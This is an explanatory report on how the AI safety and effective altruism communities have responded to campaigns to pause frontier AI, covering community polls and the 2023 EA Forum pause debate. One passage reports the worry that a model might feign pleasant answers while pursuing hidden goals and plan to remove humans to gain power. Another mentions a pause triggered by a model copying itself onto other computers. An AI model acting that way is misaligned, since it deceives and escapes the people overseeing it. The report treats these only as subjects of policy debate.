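# How the AI Safety and Effective Altruism Communities Have Received Pause Activism

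## Who the pause activists are and whom they are addressing

Pause activism is public campaigning, including protest and lobbying, for a halt to the development of the most advanced AI. It became organised in the spring of 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its best-known groups are PauseAI, PauseAI US and StopAI. The activists want to stop the frontier AI companies (those that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), and most activists want governments to do it. But they have put a good deal of their effort into persuading people who already share their fear of advanced AI.

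Those people belong to two overlapping communities. The AI safety community includes the researchers, policy staff, funders and writers who work to prevent catastrophe from advanced AI, some of them at AI companies. Many worry most about existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's future. Effective altruism (EA) is a wider movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the best ways to help others, in global health and animal welfare as well as AI. EA supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety research, and outsiders now find it very hard to tell the two apart, according to *The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

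Both communities also have close ties to the AI companies. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which introduced general readers to existential risk from AI, helped motivate the founding of OpenAI. Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), the main funder of AI safety work, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. When a StopAI protester jumped on stage at the Effective Altruism Global conference in February 2025, the speaker was Neil Buddy Shah. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* notes that Shah runs a global health charity and chairs Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

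The ties are also social, and three people have described them through a comparison with oil companies and environmentalists. In an August 2022 essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined the two as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. Holly Elmore, who now leads PauseAI US, extended the comparison to dating in a 2024 interview, The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. Daniel Filan, a researcher at the AI testing organisation METR, said in a survey of 17 AI safety experts that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, one might suspect that something had gone wrong.

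### Why so few people argued for slowing AI before late 2022

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) reported that people worried about extinction from AI had mostly dismissed or ignored the idea of building it more slowly or not at all, though they might be expected to propose it. Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, cautioned that the community is large and that she had seen only her corner of it. People were already trying to avoid speeding AI up, and some thought about coordinating a slowdown later, but she found no serious consideration of slowing it down now.

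Over months of conversation, Grace had collected people's reasons for not trying to slow AI down. Some argued that slowing AI in the United States might hand the lead to less careful developers elsewhere, and that worldwide coordination looked hopeless. Some said that campaigning against AI researchers would betray friends whose goodwill gave safety people a hearing inside the companies. Others held that the best safety research needs models close to the dangerous ones, or that ordinary people could never follow the argument. Grace also listed motives that people would be less keen to defend, including the hope of living to see the utopia that AI might bring, a dislike of sounding like a Luddite, and a habit of hearing "slow down AI" as a euphemism for sabotage. She thought the idea of slowing AI had become nearly taboo.

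According to Transformer, early AI safety people also favored secrecy because they feared that public attention would itself start a race to build superintelligence. The effect of Bostrom's book on OpenAI's founders suggests that this fear had some basis. Elmore, though a critic, gives a sympathetic account. She told The Inside View that politicians would have thought the subject crazy, so what remained was to solve the problem technically and to influence the people building AI.

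Grace mainly complained of a double standard, since the people who thought a slowdown absurdly ambitious had themselves spent some fifteen years trying to design a safe superintelligence. She also pointed out that societies regularly hold back valuable technologies, such as human cloning and nuclear energy, often without any treaty.

She answered the arms-race objection with three small games. In each, two sides choose whether to build, and a side that builds loses one unit. In an ordinary arms race, a side that builds alone also takes ten units from the other. In the "suicide race", building by either side destroys everything, and each side loses ten units. In the third game, the probability of that destruction is 50%. The payoffs to one side are as follows.

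| Game | Both build | Only this side builds | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | −1 | +9 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −6 | −1 | −10 | 0 |

Whatever the rival does, building is always the better move in the arms race and never in the suicide race. When the chance of destruction is 50%, the best move is to copy the rival, so two sides that can see each other holding back have no reason to start. With these payoffs, building is better regardless of what the rival does only while the chance of destruction is below 45%. Grace stressed that all the numbers were invented and that the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the price of the research. If extinction meant losing a hundred units instead of ten, the 45% threshold would drop to about 8%. People in these circles call a person's own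 estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe their p(doom). It matters so much to them because executives with a low p(doom) may sincerely see an arms race where activists see mutual suicide.

Grace's essay appeared on 22 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's release. Slowing AI became a respectable topic in these circles at that point, but the timing makes it hard to say how much of the change Grace caused. She said that other people had recently begun to think the same. Elmore, who had followed AI safety through EA for about ten years, took up the cause only in April 2023, after an open letter and several polls showing public support for regulation.

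### The 2023 letter and the groups that followed

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* on 22 March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors", and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce. The institute explained in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that general AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. No such pause followed, although Struckman and Kupiec, in *Why They're Worried* (2023), counted over 50,000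 signatures within two months. The institute's page now shows 31,810.

PauseAI took its name from the letter. The Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded it in Utrecht in May 2023, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder, as Goldman reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). PauseAI, whose chief executive is Maxime Fournes, coordinates a network of national groups. About two years after its founding, it had over 600 members and chapters in 13 countries by its own count, which is small for a protest movement.

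PauseAI US is a separate organisation from PauseAI, and one group's statements may not represent the other's views. Elmore, the founder and executive director of PauseAI US, has a doctorate in evolutionary biology from Harvard and worked on wild animal welfare at a think tank before turning to AI. In 2026 PauseAI sent an email publicly withdrawing its endorsement of PauseAI US's leadership and condemning attacks on people's character. Volunteers discussed the email under the heading *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*.

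StopAI is the most confrontational of the three. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both previously involved in PauseAI, started it in 2024 to practise civil disobedience, such as blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, explaining that they had wanted to break the law in their protests, which PauseAI forbids. StopAI says that it removed both founders in 2025 and that its current leaders are committed to nonviolence.

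The groups differ in how much they want from the AI safety community. StopAI's members have heckled its events and attacked some of its best-known writers. PauseAI seeks its support. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes urged the community to treat movement-building as a core way of reducing risk. The appeal is partly for money. In *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, Gates (2026) put grassroots groups among the worst-funded parts of the field relative to their urgency. However, Gates used to run such a group, and the organisations listed there mostly wrote their own entries.

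By late 2026 the demand for a halt had spread well beyond these circles. The partners in Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest planned for 20 October 2026, included a nurses' union, the climate group Sunrise Movement and the Women's March. The approval of AI safety researchers may matter little to these partners, but it matters a great deal to PauseAI, which shares those researchers' arguments and many of their potential donors.

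### Kinds of pause, and ways of pressing for one

People who say they support or oppose "a pause" often have different things in mind, and some apparent disagreements disappear once they say which.

- A *global pause* binds every developer. Elmore means an indefinite worldwide stop to training models more advanced than today's, ideally under a treaty like the one against the spread of nuclear weapons.
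- A *unilateral pause* is a halt by one company or country whatever its rivals do. An American ban on frontier training that left Chinese companies free to continue would be one.
- A *conditional pause* begins only when a stated danger sign or capability appears. In her 2024 interview Elmore suggested, as a tolerable compromise, a ceiling such as a model able to run a town by itself.
- *Pacing* means deliberately controlling the speed of development across companies and countries, with or without a halt. Before the 2023 letter, OpenAI had already written that the most advanced projects might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power behind new models.
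- A *responsible scaling policy* (RSP) is a company's published commitment to meet set safeguards before training or releasing more dangerous models. Anthropic's, from September 2023, sorted models into levels of danger and attached safeguards to each.

Real demands do not always fit a single type of pause. In March 2026 protesters in San Francisco asked chief executives to commit to pausing if every other company did the same. That would commit a company to joining a global pause, but not to stopping alone or in response to a danger sign. The 2023 letter called for something close to a global pause, but a temporary one, so a person could sign it and still reject Elmore's indefinite version. People also disagree about timing. During a 2023 debate on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, some writers favoured waiting for the most useful moment to pause, which Alexander called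 a "surgical pause". Elmore thinks nobody can know when that moment has come.

The other distinction concerns method. *Inside strategies* work through jobs, advice and private access, as when a worried researcher joins OpenAI's safety team. *Outside strategies* rely on public pressure, as when activists gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in February 2024. Activists often accuse insiders of safety-washing, which means making a dangerous company look responsible. But a group can work through private access and still be hostile to the mainstream field. ControlAI, a campaign group founded in 2023, lobbies British parliamentarians directly and holds no demonstrations, yet it has criticised Open Philanthropy at length. An outside campaign can also be worth running even if it doesn't win its full demand. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page that it seeks a treaty but expects most of its benefit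 to come from making moderate safety measures more acceptable to politicians.

### What kinds of evidence there are

Four kinds of evidence show how the two communities have received pause activism, and each is biased in a different way. Polls of the community are small and reach only those who choose to answer. Forum threads overrepresent people with strong views and time to write. Grants show what funders did, but funders often keep their reasons private. In the discussion of PauseAI's split, a commenter who was not speaking for one funder disclosed that it had refused to support advocacy. Signatures on both the 2023 letter and the 2026 statement by AI company employees are weaker evidence of support than they appear. Struckman and Kupiec, writing for a course at MIT, emailed 143 of the 2023 letter's early signatories and received 37 replies, including 21 interviews. Almost none of the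 respondents had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Silence, by contrast, can make the communities look more opposed than they are. Elmore told The Inside View that many organisations that people assume are against PauseAI are not, and that she knows this only because they talk to her in private.

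## What polls of the community show

The polls relevant to pausing AI had between 19 and about 125 respondents, and most pollsters recruited them through forum posts. Whenever pollsters asked directly, people who wanted AI slowed down outnumbered people who wanted it sped up. Far fewer pollsters asked about campaigning for a halt, and the results are a poor guide to what people think of PauseAI itself.

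### How many people want AI slowed down

Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (2024) reports the largest of these polls, which their company, AE Studio, ran in April 2024. About 125 alignment researchers, who do technical work on making AI systems act as people intend, filled in an online form. Nearly all of them came through a post on LessWrong, the main forum of the rationalists, a community interested in clear reasoning that overlaps heavily with AI safety and EA. More than 60% agreed with the statement "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development", a share Berg and colleagues described as roughly two-thirds.

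The statement combines two policies, so a researcher who wanted heavy regulation but no halt could agree with it, as could one who wanted a worldwide treaty. AE Studio also did not specify who would pause. The result is therefore better evidence of support for slowing AI than for stopping it.

Some respondents worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or METR, and 18% led or helped to lead an alignment organisation, but most were under 30 and only about 40% had been involved for two years or more. AE Studio gave $40 to charity for each respondent who had current funding for alignment research. The donations came to $3,720, which implies 93 such respondents, so about a quarter of the sample may have had no such funding. One critic suspected that busy senior researchers had skipped the survey. AE Studio replied that $40 for fifteen minutes was a good rate even for well-paid people, and that the list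 of employers was enough to answer the concern.

When they answered, most respondents did not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, within five years. They also doubted that alignment research was on track to succeed before AGI arrived. Researchers who have since changed their minds about either point may also have changed their views on a pause.

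More than a year later, Denkenberger (2025), in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, asked readers of the EA Forum a similar question. People at each extreme of the AI debate had been accusing EAs of belonging to the other, and Denkenberger wanted to find out where EAs stood. In the poll, posted on 9 August 2025, 39 voters placed themselves on a scale of 21 positions, from subsidising the fastest possible development everywhere to never building AGI. The vote counts in this table are calculated from the published percentages.

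| Position | Share | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| Never build AGI | 13% | 5 |
| Pause now in some form | 26% | 10 |
| Pause at a particular event or threshold | 21% | 8 |
| Some other regulation | 31% | 12 |
| Neutral | 5% | 2 |
| Accelerate AI in a safer US lab | 5% | 2 |

The top three rows add up to 60%. If the 39 voters were a random sample of EAs, the 95% margin of error would be about 15 points either way, so the true share could be from 45% to 75%. The 15 people who wanted a halt immediately or forever are 38% of the voters, and the same calculation gives a range of 23% to 54%. The margin for AE Studio's larger sample is about 8 points.

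But the voters were not a random sample, and the formula does not account for who chose to vote. If EAs who favoured some kind of pause were twice as likely to vote as those who did not, 60% of the votes would correspond to only 43% of EAs, or to 75% if opponents were twice as likely to vote. This kind of error can be as large as the sampling error, and collecting more votes in the same way would not reduce it. Assuming that supporters were twice as likely to respond would also cut AE Studio's two-thirds to half.

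People who answer AI polls may be unusual among EAs. Alongside its survey of researchers, AE Studio surveyed about 250 EAs who did not work on technical alignment. They tended to rate global health and animal welfare as more promising than AI risk. They also overestimated how promising other EAs thought AI risk was, predicting an average of 4.43 on a five-point scale when the actual average was 3.84. EAs who mainly care about global health may well ignore a poll with 21 positions on AI policy.

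Even so, uneven turnout can't easily explain Denkenberger's conclusion that EAs looked much more like people who want AI stopped or paused than like people who want it accelerated. Twenty-three voters chose some kind of halt and two chose acceleration. If the two groups were the same size among EAs in general, supporters of a halt would have to have been more than eleven times as likely to vote as supporters of acceleration.

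A survey of a wider population found something similar, though on very thin evidence. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people in machine learning and received 111 replies. At most ten respondents (about 9%) were safety researchers, and most of those came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge. Field asked when humanity should build AGI, defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The choices were never, "eventually, but not soon", soon but not as fast as possible, and as fast as possible. Safety researchers mostly picked "eventually, but not soon", while people in industry were more divided. Both people who want a long pause and people who would be content with strict regulation could choose that answer.

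### Global, unilateral and conditional pauses

Denkenberger's scale allowed each EA only one position. In the same month, LessWrong readers answered a version called *Poll on De/Accelerating AI*, which let them agree or disagree with each position separately. About 30 people voted. They most strongly supported pausing now, provided the pause was global. They also strongly supported making AI progress very slow, pausing after a major disaster, and pausing if AI began to greatly accelerate AI research. They moderately supported a shutdown lasting decades and strongly opposed the option of never building AGI.

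Support for a unilateral pause was near zero, far below support for a global one. Because the tally could also register strong opposition, the near-zero score probably means that agreement and disagreement roughly cancelled out. The EA option "pause now in some form" covered both global and unilateral pauses. If the EAs resembled the rationalists, most of the ten who chose it had a global pause in mind.

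Comments on the EA poll show that some votes matched the labels only loosely. A voter called bhrdwj cast one of the only five votes at the end of the slider that stood for never building AGI, but explained that the vote was meant to stress enough slowdown and good coordination, not a total shutdown. Another, Arepo, voted for moderate regulation and then noticed several conditional pauses further along the scale that also seemed reasonable. A third would have accepted anything from a law like SB-1047, a failed California bill on AI safety, to limits on access to AI like those on nuclear technology, but found the stronger measures uncomfortably authoritarian.

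That discomfort may be fairly common. AE Studio trained a statistical model to predict alignment researchers' opinions from their personalities and moral values. Researchers' scores on valuing liberty were the best single predictor of their answer about pausing. So two researchers with the same p(doom) might disagree about a pause because they disagree about how much power governments should have.

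Many people who wanted a pause still accepted working at AI companies. In Denkenberger's second poll, on what individuals may do, between 67% and 74% of the 27 voters thought it acceptable to work at an AI lab in some capacity. About half of these accepted even capabilities work, which makes models more powerful. Only about 7% thought it wrong to use AI at all. LessWrong voters also accepted safety jobs at both the more and the less careful companies, and accepted paying for AI, though not investing in it. One EA voter pointed out that the question concerned what is permissible, which is a lower standard than what is best. Even so, the results are awkward for activists who treat a job at a frontier company as a betrayal of the cause, since many people who share their policy evidently disagree.

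### Surveys of leaders and invited experts

Forum users do not decide who gets grants or jobs. Denkenberger's figures came up again in October 2025, in the discussion of *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* The person citing them conceded that a typical forum user might not represent EA's money, power or influence. Someone replied that the poll was good to see, but that these were the important part.

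Two surveys come closer to the people who have that influence, although neither included a direct vote on pausing. In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA's main conferences, wrote to 54 AI safety experts before a meeting of EA leaders. Nineteen replied. Their suggestions for what AI governance needed included "a ban or pause on AGI", regulation of computing power, auditing rules and people with better communication skills. Justen and colleagues compared the results to a brainstorm because respondents had not rated each other's suggestions. The list therefore shows that at least one invited expert wanted a ban or pause by 2023, but not how many agreed. The researchers also advised reading the results as the views of experts whom experienced CEA employees know well.

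The other survey, from February 2026, covered attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a small CEA event for leaders in the field. Fifty-nine agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their median date for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Respondents could choose up to three kinds of work that most deserved significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy ranked near the top, while only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth out of 14.

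Leaders now wanted more advocacy than technical research, which is striking because in 2022 Grace had described a community in which campaigning to slow AI was almost taboo. But "advocacy" could mean either lobbying for transparency rules or marching for a halt. The organisers offered no separate category for a pause, and one respondent complained that a slowdown, pause or moratorium should be its own category and should get much more. The respondent admitted that it would be "a heavy lift" but thought the alternatives fragile.

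Critics on the EA Forum objected to calling these people the leaders of AI safety. One argued that CEA had selected guests partly for agreeing with a particular cluster of EA ideas, and that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Another listed five schools of thought that the guest list might neglect, including PauseAI's, and suggested checking whether CEA had invited the sharpest opponents of the consensus, who in PauseAI's case would probably be Elmore. This critic, who did not know who had been invited, guessed that the event would score about average on this test. An attendee said that about half of the five schools were decently represented.

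If few pause advocates attended the summit, the survey probably understates support for a halt among people who work on AI safety as a whole. It may still be fairly accurate about the views of those who advise funders and run established organisations, whose approval PauseAI has had the most trouble winning.

### Wanting a pause, campaigning for one and backing PauseAI

A person can support a pause without thinking activists should campaign for one now, and can favour such a campaign but dislike PauseAI. *The International PauseAI Protest*, a post promoting demonstrations in seven countries on 21 October 2023, explained how a pause and the campaign for it could have opposite effects. A pause might be harmful because computer chips would keep improving and AI would leap ahead once the pause ended, but calling for one could still be useful if it pushed companies to try harder on safety. Or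 a pause might give researchers the time they need, while the campaign for it turned companies against people who worry about existential risk.

Some support for a pause depends on timing. In the comments on the EA poll, Denkenberger feared that the world might get only one chance to pause, but thought a pause could be worthwhile if AI progress became much faster than it was in August 2025. Someone with this view counts as a supporter in a poll about conditional pauses but might still decline to join a protest.

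Hardly any of the evidence concerns campaigning directly. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports interviews with people in the field about what mistakes the AI safety movement had made. "Advocating for an unhelpful pause to AI development" was among the most common themes, although there was no consensus. Interviewees also said the movement had supported the leading AI companies and so helped to start a race, a criticism that activists would recognise. It is unclear from the word "unhelpful" whether the critics disliked every pause or only the kind that activists were demanding at the time.

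In October 2025, Miller asked in *Joseph Miller's Quick takes* (Miller, 2023), a running thread on the EA Forum, whether protests for a pause, stop or slowdown had so far had a positive, negligible or negative effect on the world. This question was cleaner because a reader who wanted a global pause could consistently choose any of the three answers. In February 2026, writing about an upcoming PauseAI UK demonstration, Miller said that the vast majority of people in AI safety like the idea of broad coalition protests in theory but in practice have misgivings about marching with groups that don't emphasise existential risk. This is one organiser's impression, but it suggests that even a poll about protest in general could overstate support for an actual protest.

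Activists sometimes treat answers to one survey question as answers to another. In *Our current big stupid*, a PauseAI volunteer summarised survey results that match AE Studio's as showing that most alignment researchers support a pause "to give alignment research time to catch up", and then recommended PauseAI as a way to act on the results. AE Studio's statement did not include that reason, and it covered dramatic slowing as well as pausing. Agreeing with it also did not mean endorsing an organisation. The volunteer commendably disclosed the connection to PauseAI, but the survey gives little support to the recommendation.

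Not all newer polls have covered a pause. In June 2026, Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward asked EA Forum readers seven questions in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies*, including whether aligned AI would avoid moral catastrophes for animals, but none were on that topic.

By late July 2026, more than 1,200 workers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta had signed a request for the US government to help build a plan for slowing AI (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The count doesn't show what share of staff want a slowdown, because it leaves out everyone who disagreed or never saw the request.

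*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a survey of staff at the leading AI companies. The survey would be an early step in organising a pledge by researchers there to walk out together once a set condition was met. The initial list of companies included Alibaba and DeepSeek as well as the American ones, and the proposal raises the question of whether Western researchers would still take part if the Chinese companies were left out.

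## The argument over whether a pause would reduce risk

LessWrong voters strongly supported a global pause and were lukewarm about a unilateral one. Many of the arguments behind that difference date from September 2023, when Ben West of CEA hosted a week of essays about pausing AI on the EA Forum. According to Scott Alexander, who summarised the debate, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous. But they disagreed about what "pause" meant, whether governments could bring one about, and whether it would make things better or worse.

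Alexander reported that the debate's organisers could not find anyone to defend the six-month halt in the Future of Life Institute's letter, although many participants had signed it. Most people thought companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big models anyway, and that the race would carry on as before once the pause ended. The serious proposals were for longer pauses enforced by governments, which would ban the training of models above some limit, such as the computing power used to train GPT-4, track powerful chips at home and refuse to export them to countries that did not take part.

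### Whether safety research would stall

Alexander complained that most participants posted an essay and barely engaged with anyone else's. The exception was the long argument under Belrose (2023), *AI pause will likely backfire*. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, started from the premise that governments don't pause most new technologies, so advocates of a moratorium must show that its benefits clearly outweigh its drawbacks. A reader replied on the LessWrong copy, *AI pause will likely backfire (Guest Post)*, that most technologies have almost no chance of causing a catastrophe. The reader argued that Belrose's burden of proof no longer applies for anyone who thinks AI has a significant chance of causing one, and that the evidence that AI could cause catastrophes had already met most of that burden.

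Belrose argued that a pause would stall alignment research and let mistaken theories become entrenched because nobody could test them. In Belrose's view, engineers make complex systems safe by seeing how they fail and correcting them, and a pause would leave alignment researchers with nothing stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose thought they could already align fairly well. Belrose thought the same thing had happened before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020, when alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study. Belrose judged their theoretical work from those years to be of little use and perhaps harmful. Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one of Belrose's examples, got some things right and even described something like the direction alignment research later took.

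Other commenters doubted that alignment was going well. A model that gives pleasant answers to the people who control it may have good goals, or it may have different goals that pleasant answers help it achieve. Belrose thought the second case unlikely because training adjusts every connection in a neural network in whatever direction improves its score, and a secret plan to kill people would not improve it. One commenter answered that planning ability does improve the score, and that a very good planner might conclude that getting rid of humans would help it gain power. The commenter doubted that researchers could reliably tell such a model from a safe one.

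In the comments on *AI pause will likely backfire*, a reader asked what optimism about alignment had to do with pausing. Belrose replied that if alignment is likely to succeed, there is less to gain from a pause, so its side effects matter more. The reader pointed out that any harm a pause did to alignment would then matter less too. In the same comments, Belrose conceded that slowing AI down in general was a more reasonable position than a moratorium and harder to argue against, and that regulation based on tests for dangerous capabilities sounded good. David Manheim, who had argued for a moratorium, concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions and very little was about values.

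### Hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is unused computing power that builds up during a pause and becomes available for training when the pause ends.

1. The power of an AI system depends on its hardware as well as its software.
2. Most pause proposals, including PauseAI's and the 2023 letter, would stop the training of large models and leave chip development alone.
3. Chips would therefore keep improving, and when the pause ended every developer could use all the improvement at once.
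4. A sudden jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years, because people have less time to find and fix mistakes.

On this argument, such a pause could increase risk. Belrose estimated that the computing power a given sum can buy doubles every two and a half years, so it would grow by about 15% in six months, 16-fold in ten years and 256-fold in twenty. The argument is therefore much stronger against a long pause than against the six-month pause in the letter, although companies could enlarge the jump by stockpiling chips. It also doesn't imply that a pause would make dangerous AI arrive sooner than it would have without one, because chips would improve no faster and developers would only be catching up to where they would have been.

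The obvious reply to the overhang argument is to pause hardware too, but that would mean confronting a far larger industry. One forum commenter thought a hardware pause long enough to last ten years would effectively dismantle the chip designer Nvidia, and doubted that the public would accept the job losses. Another thought the damage would depend on the details, since the same companies could build the monitoring technology that a pause would need. A second reply is that governments could lift the pause gradually. Belrose responded that the hardware available for training would still improve faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians were unlikely to follow a careful schedule. Elmore has attributed the overhang argument to industry apologists, which doesn't answer it.

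### Displacement to less careful developers

Belrose expected that any pause governments adopted would cover only some Western countries. AI would keep advancing elsewhere, and because the developers who stopped would tend to be the more careful ones, people who care less about safety would take the lead. Belrose predicted that companies inside the pausing countries would secretly rent computers abroad, that the least cautious researchers would take jobs with foreign labs, and that other governments would invest heavily to get ahead. In 2026 critics on LessWrong described a military version of this problem, in which governments might exempt national security work from the ban and the most advanced AI would move from civilian companies to the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

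The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised the same worry in a post. One reader replied that Silicon Valley was already one of the least regulated places on Earth and asked which laxer countries were ready to receive its talent and hardware. Another forum user pointed out that China had so far done more to restrain AI than the United States had. These replies weaken the claim that development would move somewhere worse, but they don't show that foreign developers would stop.

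A treaty would avoid the problem if every major power joined. Belrose thought this very unlikely, because each country could gain enormous wealth and military power by refusing to sign or by cheating. Belrose also feared that a world authority strong enough to enforce a treaty might become a permanent tyranny, and considered either reason enough to oppose a pause. Manheim answered that arms control treaties had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without leading to tyranny, and that countries had successfully banned ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Alexander added that a government can negotiate a treaty and sign it only if enough others do, so doubts about China are no reason to delay talks.

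### A pause that never ends

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) raises the concern that a pause, if it worked, could last indefinitely. Matthew Barnett put the chance at 10% to 50% that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten extra years with no fixed end date. His first reason is that temporary bans often last. Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear power, planned for three months, became part of a complete phase-out. His second is that nobody knows how to prove a new AI system safe, so regulators who demanded proof might wait decades. A growing hardware overhang would make them even more reluctant to lift the ban.

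The third premise concerns enforcement. The price of computation has halved every two or three years since 1945, so even if a ban made chips eleven times as expensive, progress could cancel the increase in about a decade. Software improves even faster. Barnett cited an estimate that the computing power needed to match a given result in computer vision halves every nine months, which would be a ten-thousandfold reduction over ten years. Stopping software progress would mean policing small experiments and published ideas worldwide. Barnett concluded that a pause lasting more than a few decades would probably need a global police state, and that the evidence for an AI catastrophe was not strong enough to justify one.

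Another participant in the debate, an anonymous researcher at an AI company, replied that governments could ban AI research and hardware improvements directly, which seemed much easier than building a police state. Barnett had already argued that banning the research would require a police force to suppress what most people regard as free speech. Alexander found the fear of world dictatorship silly. He argued that treaties usually fail because countries don't sign or follow them, and that voters would rebel once a ban affected their laptops.

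Yet Alexander did worry about never building AI. He put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%, and the chance that a world without AI would die or decline steeply within a century at more than 50%. A person with those estimates can want a short, well-planned pause and oppose an indefinite one. Barnett also considered the harm to people now alive from delaying cures for disease and ageing.

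### Conditional and partial pauses

The anonymous researcher favoured a conditional pause. Regulators would test each new model, and development would have to stop if, for example, a model could complete 80% of the steps needed to copy itself onto other computers, with 80% reliability. It could resume only once the developer had shown that the danger would not arise. Compared with an immediate halt, this would give safety researchers stronger models to study and let political support build as evidence of danger grew. It would also ask nobody to give up what they were already doing. Most people can accept the rule that nobody should build a very dangerous system, even if they disagree about which systems are dangerous. (The researcher's separate objection, to public campaigns for a pause, belongs with the argument about alienating companies.)

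Manheim replied that negotiators need years to conclude a treaty, so governments that waited for the danger sign would start too late. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examined how companies might pause without a treaty, by agreeing to stop together if one of them found sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model.

That autumn, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, said he would pause AI immediately if everyone shared his views. His ideal pause, which might last decades, would cover chips and new algorithms as well as large training runs. But he feared that campaigning for this would produce a "partial pause", such as a ban on large training runs that left hardware and software free to improve. Progress could then be extraordinarily fast once developers found a way round the ban or politicians lifted it, and people might feel that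 the pause advocates had raised a false alarm.

Karnofsky thought a partial pause would probably help if the US Congress passed it with broad public support, even before other countries joined, because it would show them how seriously America took the threat. He thought a pause imposed by a weakly enforced executive order that the next president might cancel would probably do harm, but he had little confidence in either judgement. He preferred RSPs for the time being, since people who disagreed about the size of the risk could still agree on conditions for stopping. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

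Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, similarly thought that a lasting, enforced global pause that included hardware would reduce risk more than even very good responsible scaling policies (RSPs), but that it was unlikely without much clearer evidence of danger. He considered the effect of a halt in the West alone ambiguous because of overhang and displacement. He saw RSPs as the practical course and thought very good ones might cut the risk tenfold, but he insisted that they could not replace regulation.

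One commenter on *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* found the tenfold figure "wild" and expected even a strong treaty to reduce the chance of catastrophe only from about 60% to 50%, a cut of one sixth. Much of the gap came from differing assumptions. Christiano assumed international regulation, export controls against countries that held out, and a pause of many years if alignment proved very hard. An RSP of that kind is close to a conditional pause that governments enforce and has little in common with a voluntary company policy.

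Another reader wanted Christiano's statement about a global pause "shouted from the rooftops", because the public would hear "responsible scaling" and assume that carrying on was safe. A third agreed that a good enough pause would work but opposed saying so loudly, comparing it to making climate scientists endorse the end of capitalism. Others replied that people can say one policy would solve the problem and still recommend another as more achievable. The exchange matters for interpreting the polls, because someone who thought a global pause would work might still not have spoken in favour of one.

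### Whether an early pause spends the opportunity

Alexander described a surgical pause, in which the leading developers would stop just before AI became dangerous and resume just before their rivals caught up. If China were two years behind, the leading developers could stop for slightly less than two years. The plan's weakness is that nobody may know when dangerous AI is close or how large the lead is.

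Carl Shulman, a researcher known for detailed scenarios of superhuman AI, gave a fuller case for waiting in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA. He argued that extra time is most useful when AI is powerful and improving fastest, which he expected to happen once AI could automate AI research. Having six months instead of two at that stage could make an enormous difference. He also expected more political support for a pause by then, because the evidence would be much clearer. Finally, he argued that an early pause, especially a voluntary one, might use up the chance of a later one, and that if only the worried companies stopped, they would lose influence to the others.

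Shulman therefore supported a 2023 statement that AI posed a risk of extinction but not the Future of Life Institute's letter. He thought an early pause was probably bad on its merits, and that even if it did some good, it would be a low priority to ask of politicians because so many people would resent it. He thought the best outcome was an international deal to control the pace of progress around the time AI fully automated AI research. He said he might view a binding agreement backed by all the great powers differently.

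Elmore denied that pauses are in limited supply. She argued on the EA Forum that people would become more willing to support a pause as they got used to the idea, and that activists had to start asking now to ever get one. She also thought that the people an early campaign would supposedly alienate had never supported a pause.

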